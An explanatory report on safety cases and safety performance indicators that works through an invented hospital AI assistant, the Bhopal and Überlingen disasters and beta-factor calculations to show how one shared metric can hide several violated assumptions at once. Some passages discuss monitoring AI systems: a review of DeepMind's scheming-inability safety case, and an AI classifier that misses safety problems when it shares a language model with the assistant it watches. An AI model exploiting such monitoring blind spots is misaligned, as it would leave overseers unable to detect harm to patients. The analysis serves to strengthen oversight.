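# When a single field metric is the only watch on many safety assumptions

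## Safety cases, their assumptions and the indicators that watch them

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, aircraft, cars and hospital software, and AI developers have taken up the idea since 2024. Every safety case rests on assumptions about the system, its users and its surroundings, and some of these can become false once the system is in use. Operators therefore compare field data with fixed limits to detect when an assumption has stopped holding. This monitoring is weaker when an operator relies on a single figure, such as the rate of user complaints, to check several assumptions. If something other than safe operation keeps that figure low, the operator can miss violations of all of them at once.

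*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that the British nuclear industry formally introduced the safety case in 1965. It quotes the UK Ministry of Defence's definition of a safety case as a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe for one application in one operating environment. An argument that a tool is safe for summarising office documents therefore does not support using the same tool on a hospital ward.

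Safety cases for advanced AI are still new. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described them as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged how hard it is to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

### Claims, evidence and assumptions

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, describe three parts that most safety cases share. A claim is a true-or-false statement about the system, for example that a model cannot carry out a particular harmful task. Evidence is whatever establishes the facts, such as test results, audits, simulations or field data. The argument is the reasoning that connects the two, usually by splitting a large claim into smaller ones that evidence can support directly. Engineers often draw the result as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, a diagram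 language defined in the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021).

The notation has a separate symbol for assumptions. Astah's *Model Elements in GSN*, a short guide to the symbols, defines an assumption as "an intentionally unsubstantiated statement". An argument can't substantiate every statement it uses, so the writer of a safety case marks the unsubstantiated ones to show reviewers what the rest of the argument depends on.

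*Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) lists several ways a safety case can be deficient, including weak evidence, an incomplete split of a claim into smaller claims, and design-time assumptions that turn out false in operation. A careful reviewer could find weak evidence or a missing sub-claim at release, but could not find an assumption that was true then and became false later.

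### How an assumption fails after release

Aircraft manufacturers freeze their software after certification, but Lee and colleagues point out that the owner of an AI application often cannot, because the application runs on a language model that another company maintains and may update without notice. After an update, the owner's test results describe a model that is no longer in service. Smaller changes, such as a new prompt, document source, tool or staff workflow, can have a similar effect.

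*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) separates changes outside a system from changes inside it. In operating environment drift, which is external, the weather, traffic or user population comes to differ from what the safety case assumed. In practical drift, which is internal, operators relax a safeguard slightly to get more out of the system, nothing bad follows, and they relax another. Denney and Pai compare this to driving with the flow of traffic above the speed limit, which is not always unsafe but is generally riskier. The absence of accidents makes the new practice look justified, even though the margin that the safety case relied on has shrunk.

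For this reason, safety engineers maintain a safety case until the system is retired. Feakins and colleagues complain that work on frontier AI concentrates on deployment and says little about the rest of the system's life. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) assesses Google DeepMind's argument that its models are unable to scheme against their developers. It says that an AI safety case in operation should state the conditions under which it no longer holds, such as a change of model version or deployment context, and the events that require the developer to reassess it. Such provisions are rare so far. Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies, most of them about AI, and found that at most 10% link claims to operational monitoring and governance actions.

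### Measures, metrics and indicators

Denney and Pai define three terms for monitoring. A measure is something directly observable in the system, its environment or its development process. A metric is a value computed from measures or other metrics. An indicator is a metric with a threshold that applies over a stated exposure, which may be a length of time or a number of events. Their framework also links each indicator to the claim, assumption, requirement or safeguard it bears on in the safety case.

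The worked example is an aircraft that uses a camera and a neural network to steer itself along a runway centreline. Its distance from the centreline is a measure. When that distance grows too large, the aircraft is supposed to disengage the neural network and switch to another means of control. The number of times it fails to do so is a metric. "At most two failures in ten taxi operations, at dusk, in low visibility, on a wet runway" is an indicator.

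Suppose the fallback worked in 24 of 32 tests before release, a reliability of 75%. The airport then wants more aircraft per hour, and the operator lets the neural network stay engaged for longer before the fallback takes over. Over the next ten operations the metric records four failures, exceeding the threshold. Denney and Pai combine the old and new data and revise the fallback's reliability to about 71%. They also raise their estimate of how often the centreline markings are obscured. With both revisions, the estimated probability that the aircraft leaves the side of the runway rises by about half. If the operator also delays emergency braking, the probability rises to roughly 15 times the original estimate and exceeds the approved level of risk, possibly before any aircraft has left the runway. The figures are illustrative, but an operator could run the same standard Bayesian update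 on real data.

The metric in the example has to keep counting failures by the original rule, even though the operator has changed how the fallback works. If the operator redefined failure to match the new practice, some or all of the four failures would disappear from the count, and the indicator might never cross its threshold.

UL 4600 is a safety standard for autonomous vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). It requires indicators of this kind, which it calls safety performance indicators, or SPIs. In the definition that Ratiu and colleagues quote, an SPI compares a metric based on measured data with a threshold and uses the result to "condition a claim in a safety case". A count of passengers who found the ride uncomfortable may be useful to a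 taxi company, but it is an SPI only if a claim in the safety case depends on it.

Lagging SPIs count events that have already happened, such as collisions or other system-level incidents. Leading SPIs track conditions that engineers expect to come before a loss, such as unexpected fail-safe activations. In the runway example, the number of aircraft that leave the runway is a lagging indicator and the number of failed fallbacks is a leading one, and only the leading indicator gave any warning. Under UL 4600, developers may not rely on lagging indicators alone. The standard also strongly recommends that they compare predictions from leading indicators with what the lagging ones later recorded, and recalibrate.

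A threshold is of little use if nobody has decided what to do when the metric crosses it. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for robots and other physical AI systems, sets out five entries for every condition that an operator monitors:

- the assumption or constraint in question
- the signal, and how often it updates
- the threshold or decision rule
- the response, and its deadline
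- the person or body with authority to confirm or resolve the event

The same work adds that monitors themselves can fail, through incomplete coverage, stale information, wrong thresholds, interruptions of service or an overload of alerts.

### What an indicator can prove

Ratiu and colleagues, who work at Volkswagen companies and two German universities, explain that when an SPI crosses its threshold, its claim counts as false. The claim may still be false when the SPI stays within its threshold, so an operator who treats staying within the threshold as proof of safety is making a logical mistake.

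Chance can produce both false alarms and missed shortfalls. Denney and Pai chose the threshold of two failures in ten to confirm that the fallback works at least about 82.5% of the time. On a simple binomial calculation, a fallback with exactly that reliability would still fail three or more times in ten on about a quarter of occasions. A fallback that worked only 60% of the time would stay within the threshold on about one occasion in six. A violation is therefore best treated as evidence against the claim, which someone must then investigate. Ratiu and colleagues ask for a root-cause analysis of every violation.

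More data reduces the role of chance but doesn't close the gap between a claim and the metric that stands in for it. The runway indicator covers wet runways at dusk without crosswind. If the fallback has a fault that appears only in a crosswind, the operator can log ten thousand such landings without finding it. Some claims also have no indicator at all because, as Ratiu and colleagues note, a real safety case contains too many for engineers to attach an SPI to each.

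One proposed partial remedy is to add indicators that monitor the other indicators. One of these would flag any system-level loss that occurs while every safety performance indicator (SPI) on the lower-level claims is within bounds, because the set of indicators gave no early warning of that loss. This is a sensible check, but it works only after a loss has occurred, and only if somebody records it.

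### Common-cause failure and defence in depth

Suppose a hospital installs two emergency generators so that one can break down without cutting the power. If both are in the same basement, a flood stops both at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several items fail from one shared cause.

Defence in depth means placing several independent safeguards between a hazard and the people it could harm, so that no single failure is enough to cause the harm. In an AI example from Lee and colleagues, human reviewers are a second safeguard if automated content filters fail.

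### The hospital assistant

From here on, this report uses an invented example in which a hospital group runs an AI assistant that holds one million conversations with patients every month. Patients ask it about their medicines, appointments and symptoms, in English or Spanish.

A hospital group would have good reason to want a safety case for such a system, and England already has related rules for health IT. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* says that DCB0129 requires manufacturers of health IT systems to maintain clinical safety documentation. NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* describes compliance as a legal requirement and notes that DCB0160 applies to the organisations that adopt the technology. According to the AI and Digital Regulations Service, the manufacturer must also give the deploying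 organisation its Clinical Safety Case Report.

The invented safety case relies on six assumptions. Each was reasonable at release, and an ordinary change could make each of them false.

| | Assumption | A change that could make it false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Medicine advice is wrong in fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations | The supplier replaces the underlying language model |
| 2 | Emergencies reach a nurse within two minutes | The hospital reduces its night staff |
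| 3 | No patient sees another patient's data | A software update mixes up two patients' sessions |
| 4 | Spanish answers are as accurate as English ones | Staff add new medical guidance in English only |
| 5 | Patients ask a clinician before changing a dose | Patients grow used to the assistant and stop asking |
| 6 | The assistant does not diagnose children | Parents start to describe their children's symptoms from their own accounts |

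In a full safety case, some of these assumptions, particularly the accuracy figures, would appear as claims supported by test results. Whether a statement is a claim or an assumption hardly matters for monitoring, because the safety case depends on it either way and it may stop being true.

The six statements differ in kind. The first is an error rate, and at this volume it allows fewer than 100 conversations a month with wrong medicine advice. The data-privacy assumption allows no violations. The one about emergencies concerns a length of time, and the one about Spanish compares two groups of patients. Another concerns whether patients ask a clinician before changing a dose, which happens after the conversation ends, when the assistant has no record of what they do.

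The hospital group monitors all six assumptions with a single indicator, complaints per 10,000 conversations, and managers open a review when it exceeds a threshold. The metric is cheap and easy to explain to a board, and a rate of one complaint per 10,000 conversations corresponds to 100 complaints a month. It is also a lagging indicator, because patients complain after something has gone wrong. If the group filled in the five entries listed above for each assumption, all six would have the same signal and the same threshold.

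## What it means for one metric to hide several violations

On paper, all six of the hospital group's assumptions have a watch. To find out whether the complaint rate really watches them, the group has to ask of each one: if this became false tomorrow, would the rate cross its threshold? Where the answer is no, the indicator is blind to that assumption. Where the answer is no for several assumptions, and for the same reason, the group has common-cause blindness. That is a descriptive label, modelled on common-cause failure, and not a standard term. It applies when three conditions hold for at least two assumptions:

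1. The operator has assigned at least one indicator to each assumption.
2. If the assumption became false, every indicator assigned to it would stay within its threshold.
3. One cause explains this for all the assumptions concerned. Without that cause, at least one indicator for each of them would have crossed its threshold.

Common-cause blindness can come from an event, such as a complaint form that stops working, or from a standing limit of the metric. A hospital can have it for years and harm nobody because its assumptions happen to hold. Since it is a property of the monitoring, engineers can look for it before anything goes wrong.

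Whether a metric hides a violation also depends on the violation's size. Suppose patients normally send 100 complaints a month and managers open a review above 200. If conversations with wrong medicine advice double from 90 to 180 a month, they exceed the safety case's limit of 100, but even if all 90 additional patients complain, the total reaches only 190. If there were 10,000 such conversations, complaints from one in fifty of those patients would be enough to trigger a review. Saying that the complaint rate covers medicine advice is therefore incomplete without specifying how large an error it covers.

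### Would anybody complain?

The hospital is invented, so what follows is reasoning and not complaint data.

A late nurse is the easiest violation to notice, because a patient with chest pain who waits twenty minutes knows that something has gone wrong. But if the assistant passes 50 emergencies a month to nurses, the nurse could be late to every one, every patient could complain, and the total number of complaints would still be only 150.

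A patient who opens the assistant and finds a stranger's test results will probably notice too, although the stranger won't. One such case already breaks the assumption, and a single complaint about it would alert whoever reads it. But the metric only counts complaints, not what they say, and one complaint would not move the total past 200.

Wrong medicine advice is harder to spot, because patients ask about medicines when they don't know the answer and can't easily tell a wrong dose from a right one. Some learn of the error later from a pharmacist, while others fall ill and may not connect the illness with the assistant. A parent who asks what is wrong with a child and gets a diagnosis has received what they wanted. A patient who changes a dose without asking a clinician has broken the assumption themselves and is unlikely to see a fault in the assistant. No patient can tell that Spanish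 answers are less accurate than English ones, because each sees only their own conversations.

So the complaint rate detects few or no violations of four of the six assumptions, even when it works as designed. The form loads, staff count correctly, and patients are free to write in. But in all four cases, patients can complain only about what they recognise as a fault, and even then they may have other reasons not to report it.

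### Four problems that resemble it

An assumption with no indicator at all is a simpler problem. *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (Leveson, 2015) gives an example from the 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen, Germany. The safety of TCAS, the collision-avoidance system that aircraft carry, depended on airlines training pilots to follow it when it contradicted the air traffic controller. The airline involved had not done this for a long time, and apparently either nobody had the job of checking or nobody was doing it. A reviewer can find a gap like that by looking for blanks in the list of assumptions. That check misses common-cause blindness, because every assumption has an indicator listed.

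Several assumptions can also fail together and be detected. Suppose the supplier replaces the language model, and the new one gives wrong doses, diagnoses children and handles Spanish badly. This is a common-cause failure, but the monitoring has worked if complaints triple and managers open a review the next morning.

Common-cause blindness also differs from a single point of failure, a component whose breakdown stops the whole system. When the hospital's only login server crashes, the assistant stops and staff know within minutes. If the complaint form breaks, however, the assistant keeps answering patients, and the only symptom is a fall in complaints, which managers may take for good news.

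The last distinction is between detection, which is knowing that something is wrong, and isolation, which is knowing what is wrong. When a complaint rate rises above its threshold, managers have detected a problem but not isolated it, so they know that they have to look but not where. This is milder than failing to detect the problem, because somebody is looking. But it can turn into that failure, as an industrial disaster shows.

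In December 1984, a storage tank at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, released tons of methyl isocyanate (MIC), a highly toxic ingredient, and killed more than 2,000 people. According to *Rethinking Bhopal*, an engineering analysis from the Bhopal Medical Appeal, a charity that treats survivors, the tank's high-temperature alarm could go off because the pump that circulated the MIC through the refrigeration unit had broken down, or because the MIC was contaminated, which could start a runaway reaction. The pump broke down several times a year, and the alarm then stayed on until someone repaired the pump, so contamination could not set it off during that time. The tank had no separate indicator, such as a high-pressure alarm, to distinguish the two faults.

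The same thing could happen at the hospital if a faulty appointments page kept complaints above the threshold of 200 for a month. Managers would know about the page and be waiting for a fix. If wrong medicine advice also increased that month, any extra complaints would not cross a new threshold.

### Indicators that share a source

Shared dependence is easier to see in a table with assumptions as rows and indicators as columns. The hospital currently monitors all six assumptions with one indicator, so its table has six rows and one column.

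Suppose the managers notice this and buy an AI classifier, a program that reads every conversation and complaint and attaches labels such as "wrong medicine advice" or "emergency". From the labels they compute four indicators, each per 10,000 conversations. "Harmful advice" counts conversations with a wrong medicine answer or a diagnosis of a child. "Late emergencies" counts emergencies that took more than two minutes to reach a nurse. "Language gap" is the medicine-error rate in Spanish minus that in English. "Safety complaints" counts only complaints about safety.

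Since every indicator rests on measures, the table can continue downwards to the places where those come from.

| | Harmful advice | Late emergencies | Language gap | Safety complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Assumptions* | | | | |
| 1. Medicine advice is accurate | ● | | | ● |
| 2. Emergencies reach a nurse in time | | ● | | ● |
| 3. No patient sees another's data | | | | ● |
| 4. Spanish is as accurate as English | | | ● | ● |
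| 5. Patients ask before changing a dose | | | | ● |
| 6. The assistant does not diagnose children | ● | | | ● |
| *Sources* | | | | |
| Conversation log | ● | ● | ● | |
| Nurse call log | | ● | | |
| Complaint form | | | | ● |
| AI classifier | ● | ● | ● | ● |

The upper half looks healthy because four of the six assumptions have two indicators each, and the names suggest four kinds of evidence. In the lower half, every cell in the classifier's row is filled.

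If an update leaves the classifier unable to recognise most safety problems, all four indicators improve in the same week. Recorded harmful advice falls towards zero, and the language gap shrinks because the figures for both languages are near zero. Emergencies the classifier misses are not counted as late, and complaints without a safety label are not counted at all. A manager could easily read the agreement between the indicators as confirmation that safety has improved. If the classifier instead gets worse only at recognising errors in Spanish, the language gap makes Spanish appear to be the safer language.

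Bhopal had the same structure, with several safeguards depending on one pump. In March 1985, a director of Union Carbide, the American company behind the plant, listed seven safeguards that should have prevented a release, according to the Bhopal Medical Appeal. They included refrigeration, the temperature alarm, an empty spare tank, a scrubber to neutralise escaping gas and a flare to burn it. But the refrigeration needed the circulation pump, and the alarm was useful only while the refrigeration ran. Operators also needed the pump to move contaminated MIC to the spare tank or the scrubber. Bloch (2019), in *MIC Storage System Hazard Analysis*, sets this out in a table using Layer of Protection Analysis, a method that credits a safeguard with reducing risk only if it is independent of the others. A refrigeration unit might nominally fail once in ten years, but Bloch gives this one no credit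 because it requires a working pump. Given the pump's record of breakdowns, the method predicts about one release in the first ten years. Companies that use the method typically require roughly one in ten million for a toxic release that could reach a community.

A correct table can also go out of date. *The Bhopal Gas Tragedy* (Bloch and Vaughen, 2024) describes how the plant's nitrogen supply came to do three jobs. Engineers installed it to prevent fires by keeping air out of the tanks. Because the nitrogen also kept moisture out of the vent pipes, they built those pipes from carbon steel, which rusts, instead of stainless steel. When the transfer pumps proved unreliable, operators began to push MIC out of the tanks with nitrogen pressure. This required closing the vent valve, which stopped the flow that kept the pipes dry. The pipes rusted, the rust helped to form deposits that clogged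 them, and staff began to wash them out with water, which must never reach the tank. The supply line had an alarm for low nitrogen pressure, but closing a valve on the far side of the tank would presumably not have lowered that pressure. The alarm therefore didn't cover the assumption that nitrogen was keeping the pipes dry, which the plant came to rely on after the designers had chosen the alarm.

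### When one decision breaks the assumption and the alarm

In the classifier example, the faults in the monitoring and in the assistant are separate events, and patients are in danger only if they overlap. Sometimes one decision causes both faults.

According to the operating manual quoted in the Bhopal Medical Appeal's *The Crime of Union Carbide*, staff at the Bhopal plant were to run the refrigeration continuously, keep the tank below 5°C and set the alarm at 11°C. The alarm was the indicator for the assumption that the tank would stay cold. In June 1984 the plant shut down the refrigeration, which Leveson thinks was most likely to save money. On her account, the plant also raised the alarm threshold to match, so it no longer had any early warning of rising temperatures.

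Other accounts differ about the alarm. Loss Prevention Bulletin's *Bhopal* (1985), a summary of Union Carbide's investigation, says staff disconnected it and did not reset it to a higher temperature. The Institution of Chemical Engineers' *Lessons Learned Database* also says it was disconnected, when the refrigeration went out of service. Slides in Bloch and Vaughen's *It Happened 40 Years Ago* (2024) show the alarm still set at 11°C while the tank was at 15 to 20°C.

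The disagreement over what staff did to the alarm matters less than it might seem, because stopping the refrigeration was enough to remove the plant's early warning. At 15 to 20°C, an alarm set at 11°C is permanently on, and it could not signal the start of a reaction whether staff let it ring or unplugged it. Raising the threshold to just above 20°C might have given some warning, but later, with less time to act.

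The alarm had monitored two assumptions, that the tank was cold and that nothing was reacting inside it. Denney and Pai's rule that a metric keeps its original definition when operators relax a safeguard would have left the threshold at 11°C. The alarm would then have rung continuously, and correctly, because the tank was warmer than the manual allowed. But the plant would still have needed a second indicator to detect a reaction.

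The tank did have a pressure gauge, and Loss Prevention Bulletin gives its readings for the night of 2 December. At 10.20 p.m. the pressure was 1.1 bar. By 11 p.m., after a change of shift, it was 1.7 bar, which the operator took for normal because the permitted range was 1.1 to 2.7. The sign of trouble was that the pressure had risen by more than half in forty minutes, but a fixed limit doesn't flag a rise that stays within it. A little over an hour later the gauge read 3.1 bar, and then it reached the top of its scale.

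Unlike Bhopal, the Überlingen accident required a coincidence. Maintenance work had disabled the audible alert that should have warned the controller of a conflict between two aircraft, and he did not know it. For some time, the control centre had also been leaving one controller on duty at night, although the safety arrangements assumed two. Leveson describes these as separate practices that coincided on one night.

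The hospital could unintentionally set up a watch that is most likely to fail when the assumption it checks fails. If the night nurses who respond to emergencies also answer the complaints line, a cut in night staff delays the response and leaves complaints unanswered. If the assistant and the classifier run on the same supplier's language model, an error in a new version may lead the assistant to give a wrong dose and the classifier to label it as correct.

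### The case for a broad outcome measure

The hospital's managers can reasonably reply that a specific indicator only covers an assumption somebody wrote down. Suppose the assistant starts sending patients to a clinic that closed last month. None of the six assumptions covers clinic addresses, so an indicator for Spanish accuracy or late emergencies would never show the problem, but patients who found the clinic closed would complain at once.

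Having many specific indicators is not enough either. Leveson reports that NASA's Space Shuttle programme was collecting 600 metrics a month just before it lost the shuttle Columbia, and none of them helped to predict the loss. She wants every indicator to trace back to "one or more assumptions", so one indicator can cover several. She also uses broad outcomes as triggers for review. If a hazard that the engineers thought they had prevented occurs, the whole safety process should be reviewed, even if nobody was hurt, because their analysis missed something.

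The managers can also argue that a single figure pools more data. They are partly right, because pooling makes it easier to detect a small deterioration spread across the whole service. If complaints arrive independently of one another, a monthly total that averages 100 varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 10. A fault that makes every kind of complaint 30% more common raises the total to 130, three standard deviations above normal. If the same complaints are split into six equal categories of about 17, each with a standard deviation of about 4, the fault adds only about five to each, too few to stand out in any one category.

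A single total hides a rise in complaints even more when the rise is concentrated in one category. Fifteen additional complaints about medicine advice raise the total by one and a half standard deviations, which happens by chance about once a year. If medicine complaints are counted separately, the same fifteen nearly double the count, a rise of more than three and a half standard deviations. A violated assumption will often cause a concentrated rise like this, because each assumption concerns one part of what the assistant does.

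Serious outcomes are also rare, so a metric that counts only those needs a great deal of use before it is informative. For their self-steering aircraft, Denney and Pai set a general indicator of at most one sideways runway departure per million taxi operations, whatever the conditions. For operations at dusk on a wet runway, which make up a tenth of the total, the limit is one in 100,000. Their indicator for the fallback needs only ten operations. They keep both general and specific indicators, and the general one covers conditions that the specific ones leave out.

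The defence therefore gives the hospital a good reason to keep its complaint rate, but it does not show that the rate can replace the other indicators. The closed clinic was discovered because patients could see the locked door. The complaint rate misses violations that patients cannot see, whether or not the hospital foresaw them. Complaints may also come after a hazard has occurred, and Leveson notes that a check made then is "likely too late to prevent a loss". How much a broad measure adds in practice depends on how many unforeseen violations people report before the harm is done, which cannot be worked out by arithmetic.

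## How sharing a metric changes the odds of hidden violations

The hospital group uses one indicator for six assumptions instead of one for each. In the simplest model, sharing the indicator doesn't change the average number of hidden violations, but it makes several more likely to occur together.

### The same average, grouped differently

Suppose that in a given month each of n assumptions is false with probability p, each indicator is blind with probability q, and all these events are independent. Suppose also that an indicator that isn't blind reveals every violation it covers. A violation stays hidden when an assumption is false and its indicator is blind, which has probability pq, so the expected number of hidden violations is npq.

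That result holds whether or not the assumptions share an indicator, because expected values add even when events are linked. For the hospital, let n = 6, p = 0.1 and q = 0.05, which are invented values with p deliberately high. The expected number of hidden violations is 6 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.03 a month under both arrangements.

If a million hospital groups in this position each had one shared indicator, 50,000 of those indicators would be blind. The groups with blind indicators would average 0.6 false assumptions each, which makes 30,000 hidden violations. If each group had six separate indicators, 600,000 of the six million assumptions would be false and one in twenty of those violations would be hidden, which again makes 30,000. Sharing an indicator therefore doesn't change the total, but it confines the hidden violations to 50,000 groups instead of scattering them across the whole million.

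The probability of at least one hidden violation is q(1 − (1 − p)ⁿ) with a shared indicator and 1 − (1 − pq)ⁿ with separate indicators. The other rows below follow from the binomial distribution.

| Hidden violations in a month | One shared indicator | Six separate indicators | Shared ÷ separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 0.023 | 0.030 | 0.8 |
| At least two | 0.0057 | 0.00037 | 15 |
| At least three | 0.00079 | 0.0000025 | 320 |

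Sharing looks worse once the third row is considered. It looks slightly better in the first row alone, because the same number of hidden violations occurs in fewer months.

### When grouping matters

If the damage from each hidden violation simply adds up, the hospital should expect the same harm under both arrangements. If one hidden violation is as bad as several, the shared indicator is slightly safer.

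Sharing a metric matters most when assumptions back one another up. Wrong medicine advice does less damage if patients ask a clinician before changing a dose, and a patient who takes the wrong dose anyway has a better chance if emergencies reach a nurse quickly. Suppose serious harm requires all three assumptions to be false, and managers can prevent it by discovering and repairing any one of them. Each assumption is independently false with probability p = 0.1, and each indicator independently fails to reveal violations with probability q = 0.05. With a shared indicator, all three assumptions are false and hidden with probability p³q, or 0.00005. With separate indicators, the probability is p³q³, or 0.000000125, which is 400 times smaller.

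For k assumptions that back one another up, sharing a metric makes a joint failure 1/q^(k−1) times as likely to go unseen, where q is the probability that an indicator misses a violation. At q = 5%, this ratio is 20 for two assumptions and 400 for three. The ratio grows as indicators improve. At q = 1%, it is 10,000 for three assumptions, although an unseen failure is less likely than at 5% whether the indicators are shared or separate.

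The shared metric could be blind in only about one month in 6,400, instead of one in 20, if it were to match six separate indicators on the chance of three or more hidden violations. One metric is plausibly easier to look after than six, so it may be blind less often, but the improvement would have to be very large.

The model also overstates how well the shared metric works. It uses the same q for every assumption, but the hospital's complaint rate, even when working as designed, detects few or no violations of four of the six assumptions. The model also assumes that managers who see an alarm find every violation behind it. In about 11% of months, two or more assumptions are false and the shared indicator is working. If managers repair the first fault they find and stop looking, at least one violation stays hidden in all those months, nearly five times the 2.3% that comes from blindness.

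### When one event causes both the violation and the blindness

The calculation so far assumes that a violation and the metric's failure to detect it are independent, but one decision can cause both. For example, cutting night staff can both delay the nurses and leave complaints unanswered.

Let c be the share of assumption-breaking events that also blind the indicator. The probability that a given violation occurs and stays hidden is then p(c + (1 − c)q). If c is one half, the shared cause alone contributes 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, ten times the 0.005 calculated under independence. The indicator may also be blind by chance during the other half of the events, which adds 0.0025 and brings the total to 0.0525. Even if only one assumption-breaking event in twenty also blinds the indicator, the probability of a hidden violation nearly doubles, from 0.005 to 0.00975.

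This also takes away much of the benefit of separate indicators. With c at one half, the probability that three or more violations stay hidden is 0.0026 with six separate indicators, about a thousand times the figure in the table. With the shared indicator it is 0.014, about 18 times the earlier figure. The shared indicator's probability is now about 5.5 times that of the separate indicators, down from 320 times.

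The expected number of hidden violations now differs too, at 0.38 a month with the shared indicator and 0.32 with separate ones, because any of the six violations can disable the shared indicator and so hide the other five. Splitting a metric into six is therefore still worthwhile, but much less so if the event that breaks each assumption often disables its new indicator too.

### A second indicator and the beta factor

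The hospital could instead give every assumption two indicators. If each indicator fails to detect a violation 5% of the time and these failures are independent, both miss it with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. Reliability engineers do the same calculation for paired valves or gas detectors, and they usually correct it for common-cause failure.

The standard correction is the beta-factor model. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) divides a component's failure rate into a fraction, beta (β), from causes it shares with its partner, and the remaining 1 − β, from causes of its own. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, includes a method for estimating β.

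Applied to blindness, the model gives a probability of βq + ((1 − β)q)² that both indicators are blind. If β = 0.1 and each indicator is blind with probability q = 0.05, the shared part is 0.005 and the independent part is 0.045², or about 0.0020, for a total of about 0.0070. Adding the second indicator therefore reduces the probability of blindness by a factor of about seven, compared with twenty if the indicators were fully independent. Strictly, β applies to failure rates, so using it on q assumes that blindness from shared causes lasts about as long as blindness from other causes.

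Adding more indicators of the same kind soon stops helping. A third indicator reduces joint blindness from 0.0070 to about 0.0051, and adding more cannot bring it below βq, which is 0.005. This simple version assumes that every shared cause disables the whole group. Hauge and colleagues describe correction factors for groups of more than two, because some shared causes disable only part of a group.

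When engineers know which component several safeguards share, they should model it directly. In one case from the same study, several emergency shutdown valves closed too slowly during a fire. The investigation found that one hydraulic unit powered all the valves and that an overhaul had probably left air in its lines. Although the event looked like a typical common-cause failure, Hauge and colleagues say the ideal model would treat the unit as a separate source of failure.

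The hospital's AI classifier is in the same position as the hydraulic unit. If it misses most safety problems in 2% of months, the four indicators computed from its labels all fail in at least those months, even if β is low for their other faults.

### What estimates of beta rest on

Hauge and colleagues estimated β from maintenance records. They and plant staff reviewed about 12,000 notifications from six Norwegian oil and gas installations. They focused on dangerous failures that no automatic check detects, which are the closest physical counterpart to a blind indicator. Staff find these failures only during a test or when they need the equipment.

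The study suggests values of β from 11% for pressure safety valves to 20% for fire dampers, with 15% for both gas and fire detectors. The industry's handbook had given 5% to 7%, so earlier calculations may have been too optimistic about redundant equipment. For the hospital's pair of indicators, raising β from 5% to 15% roughly doubles the probability that both are blind, from 0.0048 to 0.0093.

These figures are averages over installations that varied widely. Some had no common-cause failures in certain equipment groups, while others had a great many. The team also counted failures as common-cause only if staff found them during the same test or at about the same time, so the count would exclude a shared cause that disabled one detector one year and its neighbour the next.

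Where an operator lacks such records, IEC 61508 offers a checklist. Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat, in *A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology for the β-Factor Estimation*, describe its 37 questions, which cover eight kinds of defence against common-cause failure. Each answer earns a score, and the scores determine β, so β is a structured expert judgement about how well engineers have separated their equipment.

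Errors can also make the estimated risk too high. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, warns that uncertainties in its plant risk models could in some cases lead them to overstate the potential for common-cause failure. One of the two areas it identifies for revised guidance is how analysts group components, usually by similar purpose, manufacturer, maintenance or environment.

None of these works estimates β for field indicators such as complaint rates, and the data would be hard to collect. The Norwegian study had data on 1,120 shutdown valves, which staff typically test once a year, and 279 relevant failures. If the hospital tested six indicators every month and each was blind 5% of the time, it would find between three and four blind readings a year, so collecting 279 would take more than 75 years. Hospitals could pool their results, but only if they defined and tested their indicators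 in similar ways.

The value of 0.1 is therefore a placeholder for the hospital, and its managers would do better to try several values. At β = 0.5, which would fit two indicators that share half their blindness, both are blind with probability 0.026, so adding the second indicator only roughly halves the chance of blindness.

### Counting one quiet reading six times

Suppose the complaint rate stays within its threshold all month. Under the original model, with one shared indicator and p = 0.1, this is good evidence for all six assumptions.

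The metric reads quiet if all six assumptions hold, which has probability 0.531, or if at least one is false and the metric is blind, which has probability 0.023, for a total of 0.555. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the metric is blind is then 0.05/0.555, or about 9%, up from 5% before the reading. This probability rises because a blind metric is always quiet, while a working one is quiet only when all six assumptions hold. The probability that any given assumption is false is now 0.09 × 0.1, or about 0.9%, down from 10%.

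The managers can properly use one reading to support six assumptions, but they would be wrong to combine the six results as though each came from its own reading. They would then put the probability that three particular assumptions are all false at 0.009³, or about 0.0000007. Because a blind metric is blind to all three at once, the correct figure is 0.09 × 0.1³, or 0.00009, which is about 120 times as high.

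The error is far larger when managers use the six results as evidence about a single event. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new language model has made all six assumptions false. One quiet reading reduces that to one in 181. If the safety case lists the same reading under six headings and the managers update on it six times, they get about one in 576 million.

Repeated readings over time can lead to the same mistake. If an assumption has been false all year and a fixed limitation of the metric has kept it from detecting this, a second quiet month adds no evidence to the first. A manager who treats twelve such months as independent tests is counting the same evidence twelve times.

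### How confidence methods treat shared evidence

*Assurance 2.0* (2020) notes that Graydon and Holloway reviewed twelve of the many methods researchers have proposed for calculating confidence in a safety case. For its own special case, the paper calculates confidence in the top claim by multiplying together the confidence in each claim that evidence supports directly.

For the hospital, that means multiplying six probabilities of about 99.1%, which gives 94.7%. The correct probability that all six assumptions hold after the quiet reading is 95.8%. The product is slightly too low for the same reason that sharing looked slightly better in the first row of the table. But the single figure doesn't show that if any assumption is false, several are likely to be. An operator who needs to know whether three safeguards could fail at once has to calculate that separately.

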